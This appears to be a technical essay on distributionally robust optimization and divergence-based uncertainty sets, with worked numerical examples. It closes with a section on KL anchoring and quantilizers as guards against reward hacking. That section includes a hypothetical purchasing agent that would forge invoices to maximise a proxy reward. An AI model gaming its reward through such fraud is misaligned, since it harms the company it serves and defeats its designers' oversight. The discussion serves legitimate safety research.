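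Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, say that a divergence can "pop" a scenario if Q may give it positive probability when P gives it none. It can "suppress" a scenario if Q may give it zero probability when P gives it some, which requires φ(0) to be finite. The table applies both tests, using limits listed by Kuhn and colleagues. The last column comes from merging the outcomes P allows into one event and the rest into another.

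| Divergence | φ(t) | Limit of φ(t)/t | Can pop? | Can suppress? | Most probability Q can put outside P's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Q\|\|P) | t ln t − t + 1 | infinite | no | yes | 0 |
| Reversed KL, KL(P\|\|Q) | −ln t + t − 1 | 1 | yes | no | 1 − e^(−η) |
| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | ½ | yes | yes | η |
| Pearson chi-square | (t − 1)² | infinite | no | yes | 0 |
| Neyman chi-square | (t − 1)²/t | 1 | yes | no | η/(1 + η) |

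Swapping P and Q turns a divergence that can pop into one that can suppress, and the reverse. (Love and Bayraksan call Neyman's version simply the χ² distance and Pearson's the "modified" one, so it is worth checking the formula behind the name.)

Kuhn and colleagues also list the Cressie-Read divergences, a family with an index β that approaches relative entropy as β approaches 1. Only those with β below 1 allow Q to put probability outside P's support, so relative entropy is a borderline case. At η = 0.1, the most probability Q can put there is 4.9% when β = 0.5, 1.0% when β = 0.9 and 0.1% when β = 0.99. An analyst could therefore stay close to relative entropy and still allow a little probability on an excluded outcome, but would need some justification for the choice of β.

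### When a scenario actually pops

The ability to pop a scenario (raise its probability above zero) is useful only if someone has listed a scenario with probability zero. Park and Bayraksan (2020), in *A Multistage Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Water Allocation under Climate Uncertainty*, plan the water supply of a growing part of Tucson, Arizona, through the middle of the century. Two of the four divergences they use can pop scenarios, but they leave out scenarios with zero reference probability, so those divergences have none to pop.

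Kuhn and colleagues report that the literature often uses "restricted" sets, which rule out popping by definition because they contain only models that are absolutely continuous with respect to P, whatever the divergence. In the example with losses of 0, 10 and 1,000, an unrestricted total variation ball with a radius of 0.05 gives a worst-case expected loss of 51, compared with 1.5 for the restricted version.

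Love and Bayraksan prove that even in an unrestricted set, only the outcome with the largest loss can pop. All excluded outcomes add the same amount to the divergence per unit of probability, so the second player has no reason to choose any other. If P already allows the largest loss on the list, no excluded outcome can pop.

Love and Bayraksan demonstrate popping on a small problem of how much generating capacity to build, with six scenarios for demand and generator failures. They suppose that five scenarios have each occurred once and the costliest never has, so P gives each of the five a probability of 0.2. A standard formula for a 95% confidence region gives a radius of 1.107. With reversed KL, the worst model gives the costliest scenario a probability of 0.63, close to the limit of 1 − e^(−1.107), or 0.67. The probability is this high because five observations are very weak evidence.

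When the list of scenarios combines data with expert opinion about unobserved scenarios, they recommend a divergence that can "pop" a scenario, meaning give it positive probability when the reference model gives it zero. When all the scenarios come from observation, they recommend a divergence that cannot. The second recommendation has little effect, because every observed scenario already has positive probability.

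Software can accidentally "pop" a scenario, which means giving it positive probability when the reference model gives it none. The exponentials in the dual formula for relative entropy overflow on an ordinary computer when the exponent passes about 710, so Love and Bayraksan suggest capping the exponent. They warn that the cap causes artificial popping if the list includes scenarios the reference model rules out. An analyst might then think relative entropy protects against those scenarios when it does not.

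### Reversing the order of the models

Let s be the probability that Q puts outside the support of P. P gives its own support probability 1, and Q gives it 1 − s. Merging outcomes cannot raise relative entropy, so

KL(P||Q) ≥ 1 × ln(1/(1 − s)) = −ln(1 − s).

If KL(P||Q) ≤ η, Q can place at most 1 − e^(−η) of its probability outside the support of the reference model P, which is 9.5% at η = 0.1. Q reaches this limit if it multiplies all of P's probabilities by e^(−η) and places the remaining probability outside the support.

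In the three-outcome example at η = 0.1, reversing the order of the arguments in the relative entropy raises the worst-case expected loss from about 2.6 to about 96, of which 95 comes from the disaster. A decision maker using the reversed ball would pay up to 93 to cap the loss at 10, although a 1% chance of disaster would justify paying only 9.9.

The reversed order has a good justification when P is a sample. A disaster with probability s is missing from N independent observations with probability

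(1 − s)^N = e^(−N × [−ln(1 − s)]),

and the quantity in square brackets is the reversed KL. Reversed KL therefore measures how surprising it would be for the sample to have missed the disaster, which is the question that matters to someone who has never seen one. After 50 uneventful periods, a radius of ln(20)/50 ≈ 0.06 allows the disaster a probability of up to 5.8%. This is the same as the usual 95% upper limit.

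The earlier sample of 1,000 losses missed a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 100,000, so the ordinary ball gave a bound of about 1.16 when the true expected loss was 11. If the analyst lists the disaster as a possible outcome and uses reversed KL with a radius of ln(20)/1,000 ≈ 0.003, the bound is about 300. It would be about 570 if the sample contained one disaster. Both figures are much too high, but the reversed-KL bound depends far less than the ordinary one on whether the sample happens to include the disaster.

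A bound of 300 is reasonable because a disaster with a probability of 0.3% would also be missing from about one sample in twenty, and the analyst cannot tell it from the rarer one. Kuhn and colleagues describe a general version of this result, proved by Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn. Suppose an analyst wants an upper bound on the expected loss, and wants the chance that the bound is too low to shrink like e^(−rN) as the sample size N grows, whatever the true distribution. For large samples, the reversed-KL ball of radius r gives the lowest bound that achieves this. An analyst who wants a lower figure must accept a larger chance that it is too low or know something else about the disaster.

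### Moving probability without asking where

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. A radius of 0.05 lets the second player move five percentage points of probability from the outcomes with the smallest losses to the one with the largest. In the example, moving 5% from the loss of 0 to the loss of 1,000 raises the expected loss from 1 to 51.

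Kuhn and colleagues connect total variation with Peter Huber's older contamination model, in which a fixed fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary source. This makes the radius easy to interpret. Someone who thinks up to 5% of future cases may be unlike anything in P can set it to 0.05.

Neither total variation nor reversed KL accounts for where the probability goes. If the loss of 1,000 is replaced with a million, the worst-case expected loss under total variation becomes 50,001. If a still more fanciful disaster with a loss of a billion is added, it becomes 50 million. The second player then puts no probability on the earlier disaster, because only the largest loss matters. Two analysts with the same data and the same radius can therefore get answers that differ a thousandfold because one of them imagined a worse disaster.

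The analyst also has to specify the loss from the worst outcome on the list, for which there may be no data. Neither measure helps with an unlisted disaster, because only listed outcomes can be given positive probability.

### Charging for distance

A natural response is to penalize far-fetched changes more heavily. Optimal transport does this with a cost c(x, y) for moving one unit of probability from outcome x to outcome y. The transport cost between P and Q is the smallest total cost of rearranging P into Q. It is the Wasserstein distance when c is the ordinary distance between outcomes, and total variation when c is the same for every move.

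*Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) helped to establish Wasserstein balls as uncertainty sets for problems where the reference is a sample. A Wasserstein ball around a sample can contain continuous distributions because each observation's probability can spread out a little, whereas a total variation ball around the same sample contains none if its radius is below 1.

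If an excluded outcome lies at least a distance d from everything P allows, any probability placed on it must be moved at least d, so a transport ball of radius ε allows it a probability of at most ε/d. Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport*, illustrate this with a reference model that makes the outcome 0 certain. For every positive whole number t, the ball of radius ε around that model contains a model that gives the outcome tε probability 1/t. They recommend transport sets for guarding against "black swan" events, which are extreme and practically unpredictable. They add that a high enough transport cost keeps probability out of a region altogether, but strictly the cost must be infinite, since any finite cost still allows a little probability there.

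Suppose a trader has promised to pay, on each of 1,000 barrels of oil, any amount by which the price falls below zero. For simplicity, let P put all its probability on Friday's closing price of $18.27. The trader loses nothing under P and every model in a relative-entropy ball around it. The table shows the worst-case expected loss under the other two measures, which depends on the lowest price the analyst is willing to list.

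| Lowest price listed | Wasserstein ball, radius $1 | Total variation ball, radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| −$37.63 | $673 | $1,882 |
| −$1,000 | $982 | $50,000 |
| No limit | $1,000 | infinite |

The Wasserstein figure barely changes when the analyst adds extreme prices, because the probability allowed at those prices falls as their distance grows. This holds when the loss grows no faster than the distance. If the loss grew with the square of the distance, the models of Aolaritei and colleagues would have expected losses of tε², which increase without limit as t grows, so the worst case would be infinite.

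Transport sets can also require a lot of data. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) point out in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a Wasserstein ball around a sample needs a radius proportional to N^(−1/d) to contain the true distribution reliably, where d is now the number of uncertain quantities and is greater than two. With ten quantities, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. As with relative-entropy balls, though, a smaller ball can still give a valid bound.

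### Reweighting first, then moving

Dupuis and Mao wanted to compare models that relative entropy cannot, such as a chemical system that counts whole molecules and an approximation to it that varies continuously. Their Γ-divergence combines relative entropy with transport:

G(Q||P) = minimum over R of { KL(R||P) + W(Q, R) },

where W is the transport cost. The second player first reweights P to get an intermediate model R, then moves R's probability to get Q, and pays for both steps. Only R has to stay within P's support. The weighted sum that Shen and colleagues use looks similar, but it applies relative entropy to Q itself and so excludes every new outcome.

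Combining reweighting with transport can give a much smaller divergence than transport alone. In an example from Dupuis and Mao, P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q makes 0 certain, so the relative entropy is infinite. If moving a unit of probability by a unit of distance adds 100 to the divergence, transport alone gives 50, but the Γ-divergence is only ln 100 ≈ 4.6. The combination that achieves this value reweights P heavily towards values near 0, then moves the probability the short distance to 0.

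The price is a restriction on the losses. Suppose that, between any two outcomes, the loss changes by at most K times the cost of moving a unit of probability between them. Then the dual formula,

θη + θ ln E_P[exp(L/θ)],

still gives an upper bound for every model within a Γ-divergence of η, provided that θ is at least K. The disaster's loss still drops out of the expectation, and it enters only by setting the smallest θ the analyst may use.

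In the three-outcome example, let the distance between outcomes be the difference in their losses, and set a penalty of 0.01 per unit of distance. Then K = 100, and at η = 0.1 the bound is 10 + 1.05 = 11.05. The worst model gives the disaster a probability of about 1%. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit, K falls to 10 and the bound is 2.59, barely above the 2.57 from an ordinary relative-entropy ball. Protection against the disaster therefore depends almost entirely on the penalty, and data that never include the disaster cannot determine what the penalty should be.

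A loss that jumps has no finite K if P allows outcomes arbitrarily close to the jump. The contract that pays $1 million when the oil price reaches zero is one example, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

A bound of 11.05 is very close to a true expected loss of 11. But the decision maker also needs to know what protection is worth, and the distance-based sets estimate that badly. The table shows the worst-case expected loss with and without a free cap of 10 on the loss. The difference is the most the decision maker would pay for the cap.

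| Set of models | Without the cap | With the cap | Most worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy, η = 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Reversed KL, η = 0.1 | 96 | 2.8 | 93 |
| Total variation, radius 0.05 | 51 | 1.5 | 49.5 |
| Wasserstein, radius 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Γ-divergence, η = 0.1, charge of 0.01 | 11.05 | 10 | 1.05 |
| True model with a 1% disaster | 11 | 1.1 | 9.9 |

A Wasserstein radius of 10 is just large enough to move 1% of the probability from a loss of 0 to a loss of 1,000. It is also large enough to turn every loss of 0 into a loss of 10. Once the cap removes the disaster, the second player uses the same radius to make ordinary losses certain, so the cap appears to achieve very little. Different distances would give a different price. If the analyst placed the disaster and the ordinary loss at the same distance from the good outcome, the result would be a total variation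 ball, and the decision maker would overpay instead.

All four alternatives lead the decision maker to buy the cap at its price of 0.5, which the relative-entropy ball never does. But at a price of 5, the two distance-based sets would lead the decision maker to decline the cap, even though it would still be well worth buying.

### Smoothing the sample

A reversed KL ball can include models that give probability to outcomes P rules out, but every model in it must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under P. If P is the empirical distribution of a sample of a continuous quantity, each model must give positive probability to each observed value, so the ball contains no continuous distribution.

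Liu and colleagues prove that this can break the guarantee even when the loss is continuous. In their example, outcomes are uniform between −1 and 1, and the possible decisions have losses that oscillate at different frequencies. For any sample, some decision has almost its lowest possible loss at every observed value, although its true average loss is about midway between its lowest and highest. Every distribution in a ball with a radius below ln 2 keeps more than half its probability on the observed values, so the bound stays below the true expected loss. This happens with probability one for the decision selected by the method.

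Their remedy is a smoothed KL divergence,

minimum over R of { KL(R||Q) }, where R is within a Wasserstein distance ε of the sample.

An uncertainty set can allow the observations to shift by a small amount ε before the analyst applies reversed KL, which lets continuous distributions into the set. With N observations and radius r, the chance that the bound is too low for any decision then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−rN). This holds for a very wide class of loss functions, and for small ε the bound is nearly the lowest possible with this guarantee.

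The guarantee can take a lot of data to become useful. For a variant that replaces the Wasserstein distance with a related one, Liu and colleagues bound the chance of failure by (8/ε)^C × e^(−rN), where C is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the set of possible outcomes. If the outcomes lie in an interval of length 1 and both ε and r are 0.1, C is 10, and the bound falls below 5% after about 470 observations. If they lie in a square with sides of length 1, it takes more than 5,600.

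The analyst must also specify a bounded set of possible outcomes in advance. Every model assigns zero probability to anything outside this set, while the most damaging point inside it can receive as much probability as under reversed KL. Smoothing corrects for small errors in where the observations fell, but it doesn't penalize a disastrous outcome more for being farther away. In the three-outcome example with a very small ε, the worst-case expected loss is still about 96.

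### States the learner never visits

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the loss in each excluded outcome. A system that learns by trial and error has to discover its losses, and it may have no way to discover the losses in those outcomes.

A warehouse robot trains in a simulator where the floor is never wet. On a wet floor, only one of braking and steering avoids a crash, and the robot doesn't know which. A total variation ball of radius 0.05 around the simulator contains a warehouse where the floor is wet 5% of the time, so a robust robot should prepare for it. But it can't learn which action is right in the simulator, however long it trains. If a crash carries a loss of 1,000 and the robot guesses, its expected loss from crashes in that warehouse is 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25, which it would avoid if it knew the right action.

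Lu, Zhong, Zhang and Blanchet (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, study a learner that can interact only with its training environment but must guard against environments that can lead to states outside that environment's support. They prove that no method can learn efficiently in this setting without further assumptions, and they call this the "curse of support shift".

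They avoid it for total variation sets by assuming that the lowest value a robust learner can face in any state is zero. The second player then sends the displaced probability to a state whose value the learner already knows. This is reasonable if the worst outcome is a complete failure that earns nothing, whatever the learner does next. It doesn't help the robot decide between braking and steering, because it assumes that no choice can improve the outcome in the worst state.

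A relative-entropy ball avoids the strict form of the problem because its models never lead to a state that the training environment rules out. Very rare states remain difficult. At η = 0.1, the ball can raise the chance of a wet floor from one in a billion to 0.68%, but the robot would need about a billion training runs to see one.

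## Can the reference model be repaired by reserving probability for what it leaves out?

The simplest repair leaves relative entropy alone and changes the reference model. The analyst replaces P with

P′ = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where R is a distribution over the missing outcomes and ε, the reserved probability, is small. Every outcome that R allows now has positive probability under the reference, so the imaginary second player can make it more likely.

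In the three-outcome example, R puts all its probability on the loss of 1,000. As before, with ε = 10⁻⁹ and η = 0.1, the worst-case expected loss is 7.9 instead of 2.6. The disaster contributes almost 7 of that.

The change does almost no harm elsewhere. P′ gives every event at least (1 − ε) times its probability under P, so a model's relative entropy from P′ exceeds its relative entropy from P by at most −ln(1 − ε), which is about a billionth here. Enlarging the radius by that amount keeps every model that was in the old ball.

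Even after the repair, the ball may not contain the true model. The true model here, with probabilities 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, has infinite relative entropy from P but only 0.151 from P′. A ball of radius 0.1 still excludes it, and the bound of 7.9 is below the true expected loss of 11. Raising the radius to 0.151, or ε to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, would include it.

### The size of the disaster matters more than ε

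The table shows the worst-case expected loss at η = 0.1 for several values of ε and several sizes of disaster.

| Reserved probability ε | Disaster costs 1,000 | Disaster costs 10,000 | Disaster costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 38 | 376 | 3,750 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13 | 120 | 1,190 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 7.9 | 69 | 680 |
| 10⁻¹² | 5.8 | 48 | 471 |

Making ε a billion times smaller divides the bound by no more than about 8, because the largest probability the ball allows for the disaster depends on ε only through its logarithm. That probability multiplies the whole loss, so a loss ten times as large raises the bound eight to ten times. Being unable to choose between one in a million and one in a billion for ε therefore matters much less than not knowing how bad the disaster would be, which is at least as common.

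The decision maker would pay at most 5.3 to cap the loss at 10 when ε = 10⁻⁹, 10.4 when ε = 10⁻⁶ and 36 when ε = 10⁻³. The cap's true value is 9.9. A reserve of one in a million therefore gives a price closer to the true value than any of the alternative sets did, but only someone who already knew the true probability could have chosen it for that reason.

The analyst also has to choose R. Suppose R divides a reserve of one in a million equally among 1,000 kinds of disaster, and one of them would cause a far larger loss than the rest. The probability of that disaster can then rise to 0.68%, compared with 1.19% if it had the whole reserve. Including far-fetched disasters therefore weakens the protection against the others only modestly, but the disaster with the largest loss will mostly determine the answer.

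It isn't enough for R to cover losses of every size, because a heavy tail under R makes the worst case infinite however small ε is. The analyst has to give R a light tail or a cutoff, and a cutoff again rules out every loss above it.

### Setting ε from an uneventful record

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the usual 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this limit to surgeons for any n above 30. For example, a surgeon with no deaths in 1,000 operations cannot rule out a death rate of three in a thousand.

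If none of the disasters listed in R has happened in n trials, the 3/n limit applies to their combined probability, so a longer list doesn't need a larger reserve. The limit is only reliable if the trials resemble the future.

An analyst who uses 3/n as the reserve is also being cautious twice, because 3/n is already an upper limit and the ball raises it further. After 1,000 uneventful periods, ε would be 0.3%, and a ball with η = 0.1 would raise that to 5.2%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen for safety can backfire when used in a later decision, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar problem in drug regulation. Regulators require companies to apply the 3/n rule to side effects that never appeared in trials, which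 can overstate how common those effects are. After trials on 1,500 patients, for example, the rule gives 1 in 500 for a reaction that nobody had, which is three times the observed frequency of a reaction that one patient had.

An analyst might use an average estimate instead of a limit. Someone who starts with every value of p equally likely, and then sees n trials without a disaster, gives a disaster on the next trial a probability of 1/(n + 2). That is about 0.1% after 1,000 trials. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.05%, and a third gives zero. The ball narrows the relative gap between the two positive values, which can rise to 3.7% and 3.2% at η = 0.1, but it leaves the zero unchanged and so still excludes the disaster. *The Role of Informative Priors* recommends starting from what is known about the event instead of relying on any of these defaults.

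Laplace smoothing applies the same idea to a list of outcomes by adding one imaginary observation to each. With 1,000 real observations and three listed outcomes, one of them an unseen disaster, the disaster gets a probability of 1/1,003. If the analyst splits it into 100 kinds of disaster, together they get 100/1,102, or about 9%. The reserved probability therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the unseen outcomes.

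*An Axiomatic Analysis of Distributionally Robust Optimization with q-Norm Ambiguity Sets* (Izunaga, Kurihara and colleagues, 2025) derives a reserve from a robust calculation. The analyst chooses estimated probabilities x, and a second player chooses the true ones from a set around the observed frequencies. The analyst's loss when outcome j occurs is −ln xⱼ, which is infinite if xⱼ is zero. Because the set includes models that allow unseen outcomes, the best estimate gives every listed outcome a positive probability. If the set is large enough, the best estimate makes all of them equally likely. The analyst must choose the set's radius instead of ε, and still needs a complete list of outcomes.

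### Estimating what the sample missed

A sample can contain some evidence about outcomes it missed. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims, and 12 of them have a cause that no other claim shares. If we remove a claim at random, there is a 1.2% chance that its cause is missing from the other 999. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's and published in 1953, uses this as the probability that the next claim will have a new cause. The estimate is the number of outcomes seen exactly once, divided by the sample size.

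The estimate is nearly right on average. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) recounts a proof that its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But in the case that matters here, it can still be wrong in nearly every sample. A sample of 1,000 losses, as in the earlier example, misses a 1-in-10,000 disaster about nine times in ten. The ordinary losses all appear many times, so the estimate is then zero even though a disaster is missing. About one time in eleven, the sample contains exactly one disaster, and the estimate is 0.1% even though nothing is missing. These errors cancel on average, but that doesn't help someone who has only one sample.

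No other formula works for every distribution either. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can always learn the probability of unseen outcomes to within a small percentage, however large the sample. The proof uses pairs of distributions whose probabilities fall by roughly half at each step but differ slightly far into the tail. Both members of a pair have a small chance, which does not vanish as the sample grows, of producing identical samples while the probabilities of the outcomes still unseen are in the ratio 7 to 5. Any formula gives the same answer for identical samples, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two distributions. Good–Turing works when there are many rare outcomes, as with a power law, and Mossel and Ohannessian conclude that for other distributions people are justified in making further assumptions.

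An error of 7 to 5 in estimating ε would hardly matter in a relative-entropy ball. Raising ε from 0.1% to 0.14% increases the largest probability the ball allows the unseen outcomes at η = 0.1 from 3.7% to 4.1%. An estimate of zero is much worse, because every distribution in the ball then rules those outcomes out, and Good–Turing gives zero whenever no outcome appears exactly once. Even an accurate estimate gives only the total probability of the unseen outcomes, so their losses must still be guessed.

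### The chance that the model is wrong

A different source for ε is the reliability of the analysis that produced P. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

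Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

This is a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report had ruled out the catastrophe, P(X|A) would be zero, but the total would still be one in a million. The reserve ε for P should therefore equal the second term, P(X|not A)P(not A).

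Ord and colleagues offer some evidence about how often arguments fail. One statistical analysis of medical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. They also examine a safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of a disaster below two in a billion per year. The study's argument needed about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would add up to 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers found a gap in the argument, repaired it, and obtained an even lower risk.

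The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is closer to an excluded outcome. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb produced 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument can lower the probability of catastrophe as well as raise it, but practically any alternative to one in a billion is higher. When the reported probability is zero, doubt can only raise it. They also accept that no argument is certain, but say that independent arguments can reduce this problem. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

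P(X|not A) is the hard part to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit to having very little idea what it should be for collider disasters. Estimates of P(not A) also vary. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests about 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 for the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider. If P(X|not A) stays at one in a thousand, increasing P(not A) from one in a thousand to one in ten raises ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. At η = 0.1, the largest probability in the ball then rises only from 1.2% to 2.3%.

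If ε already estimates the total risk, putting a ball around P′ allows for errors in P twice, once in ε and again in η. Suppose the decision maker considers every way the model could fail and concludes that the loss of 1,000 has a probability of 1%. Using P′ alone gives an expected loss of about 11 and correctly values the cap at 9.9. Adding a ball with η = 0.1 around P′ raises the disaster's probability to 8% and the value of the cap to about 79.

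### Keeping rare and ordinary outcomes apart

An analyst could avoid this by limiting the two kinds of error separately. In their 2023 article, Hansen and Sargent allow one penalty for misspecification and another for doubt about the weights on the models. The analyst could treat the disaster as one model and P as another, then let the second player distort P freely, with a large penalty for changing the disaster's weight of 1%.

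Caunhye and Alem (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling*, separate ordinary scenarios from rare ones within the uncertainty set. They plan emergency shelters for floods and landslides in a mountainous region of Rio de Janeiro state. A limit on relative entropy controls the probabilities of the ordinary scenarios, while the rare scenarios, which are all equally likely, have their own limits. No rare scenario may be more likely than any ordinary one, so with the 725 ordinary and 25 rare scenarios in their experiment, the total probability of the rare ones is at most 25/750, or 3.3%.

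A second limit comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare events occur. The limit's upper value depends only on how many rare scenarios are listed. It is 37% for one, 27% for two and 8% for 25, so listing more disasters lowers the maximum for their combined probability, which is hard to defend as a judgement about risk.

Caunhye and Alem tested the resulting plans on 18 years of records between 2000 and 2018, including two exceptional disasters in 2011 and 2016. They drew 1,000 random sets of probabilities for those years and measured unmet need for shelter, giving extra weight to poorer areas. Their best version averaged 6,122, only about 0.6% lower than the 6,158 for an ordinary relative-entropy ball. Planning without any robustness averaged 6,178.

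The gain also came from preparing less for the rare disasters. The ordinary ball placed more shelter capacity in Nova Friburgo, where the 2011 disaster affected 180,000 people, and the new method moved some of that capacity to places with more frequent floods. This was sensible given the test, in which neither disaster could have a probability above 1 in 18. The result shows that separate limits can stop a ball from exaggerating disasters on the list, but the method does not help with a disaster missing from the list.

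### Outcomes nobody can list

R needs a list of outcomes, and people discover outcomes they had never imagined. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives a theory of how beliefs should change when this happens. Ordinary learning removes possibilities and rescales the probabilities of those that remain. In this theory, a discovery adds possibilities, and the old ones keep their relative probabilities. If a newly discovered disaster gets a probability of 1%, the old probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.891 and 0.099, still in the ratio 9 to 1. This is the formula for P′ with the discovery as R, but the theory does not determine how much probability the discovery should get.

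It also applies only after the discovery. In *Awareness of unawareness* (2017), Karni and Vierø consider a person who expects to discover something but cannot say what. They show how consistent choices can reveal the probability and value this person assigns to unknown consequences, even though these may not exist. Vierø extends the account to decisions over many periods in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (2021).

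An analyst can add an outcome called "something else" to the reference model. With a probability of 1% and a loss of 1,000, it adds 10 to the expected loss, and a relative-entropy ball can raise its probability like that of any other outcome. But the analyst also needs to know how each action would change the loss. Flood insurance may do nothing about "something else", while a cash reserve that halves the loss from almost any emergency would cut the outcome's contribution to the expected loss from 10 to 5. Adding the outcome can therefore favour broad protection over narrow protection, but only if the analyst can judge which measures work against unknown problems. Karni and Vierø's theory infers the value of the unknown from a person's own choices, so that person can't use it to check whether the value is reasonable.

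Nuclear regulators deal with the same gap without putting a probability on it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in a reactor's calculated risk. Parameter uncertainty concerns inputs such as how often a pump fails, model uncertainty concerns the choice of equations, and completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the calculation leaves out. Under completeness uncertainty, a draft of its guidance includes both phenomena that nobody has recognised and known factors that analysts have no agreed way to calculate.

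The traditional answer is to combine safety margins with defence in depth. A safety margin makes a component stronger than any calculated accident requires. Defence in depth puts several barriers between the fuel and the public, so that no single failure releases radiation. Suppose an unlisted accident has a probability of 1% and would cause a loss of 1,000, and a containment building stops nine accidents in ten, whatever their cause. The building reduces the expected loss from 10 to 1 without anyone having to describe the accident first. This benefit would have no value in a calculation that gives the accident probability zero, which is a good reason for regulators to require the building by rule.

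This works well only if the barriers fail independently. If three barriers each fail in one accident out of 100, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in one accident out of a million. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the accident defeats all three at once, the total is about one in a thousand. At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. Safety analysts had to reconsider how their models treated external hazards, which many of them had thought inessential.

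The NRC also recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action for completeness uncertainty. These can catch an unknown problem that begins with small faults, but not one whose first sign is a disaster. Regulators also can't use any of these measures to determine how much margin is enough. Some analysts have tried to estimate how much risk calculations usually miss at first by comparing calculated risks with some 60 years of experience from spacecraft, reactors and aircraft. Their estimates could be used to set ε for outcomes nobody has listed, although they reflect only the surprises that have already happened.

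## Does anchoring a policy to a reference policy keep bad actions out?

An event can still happen when a model of the world gives it probability zero, so the decision maker remains exposed to it. But a policy sets the probability with which an agent takes each action, so an action with probability zero never happens. If training cannot make that probability positive, the property that makes relative entropy a poor guard against unmodelled disasters also makes it a good guard against forbidden actions.

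In KL anchoring, designers train a policy π to earn reward while keeping it close to a trusted reference policy π0. The reward is usually a proxy, a formula or learned model that only approximates what the designers want. An agent that maximises a proxy without restraint often finds actions that score well but do harm, which researchers call reward hacking. Designers hope anchoring will keep the agent within behaviour they already trust.

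### The anchored optimum

In the penalty form, the agent chooses π to maximise

E_π[r] − β·KL(π||π0),

where r(a) is the reward for action a and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(a) = π0(a)·exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = E_π0[exp(r/β)].

To see why, take logarithms and rearrange. For every action that π0 allows, r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π0(a)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

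β ln Z − β·KL(π||π*).

Only the second part depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*. A policy that takes an action π0 rules out has an infinite penalty, so it cannot be optimal. The optimal policy π* comes from the same exponential tilting that gave the worst model in a relative-entropy ball, except that the tilt is towards large rewards instead of large losses.

Suppose an agent buys supplies for a company, and its reward is the money it appears to save.

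| Action | Reward | Probability under π0 | Probability after training, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the listed price | 1 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Ask for a discount | 2 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Forge an invoice | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Forging an invoice has by far the largest reward, but its probability under the reference policy is zero, and zero times e^100 is zero. Raising the reward to a million or weakening the penalty would not change this, as long as β stays positive.

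Limiting a policy's relative entropy to the reference policy keeps out actions the reference never takes, but limiting its Wasserstein distance does not, just as with balls of models. Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) prove both points in *ReFORM* for agents that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try new actions. In that setting, a single untested action can do a lot of damage.

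If π0 gives forgery a probability of one in a billion instead of zero, the trained agent forges almost every time. Forgery has a weight of 10⁻⁹ × e^100, or about 3 × 10³⁴, while the two honest actions have a combined weight of about 3. Making forgery certain adds only β ln(10⁹), or about 20.7, to the penalty, which is less than the reward gained. Strengthening the penalty to β = 10 reduces the probability of forgery to 0.002%, but the agent then asks for a discount only 10.9% of the time, hardly more than before training.

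### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter restraint, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which might describe what a person would be likely to do. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) states the central property formally: a quantilizer takes an action a with probability at most π0(a)/q, where π0 is the base distribution.

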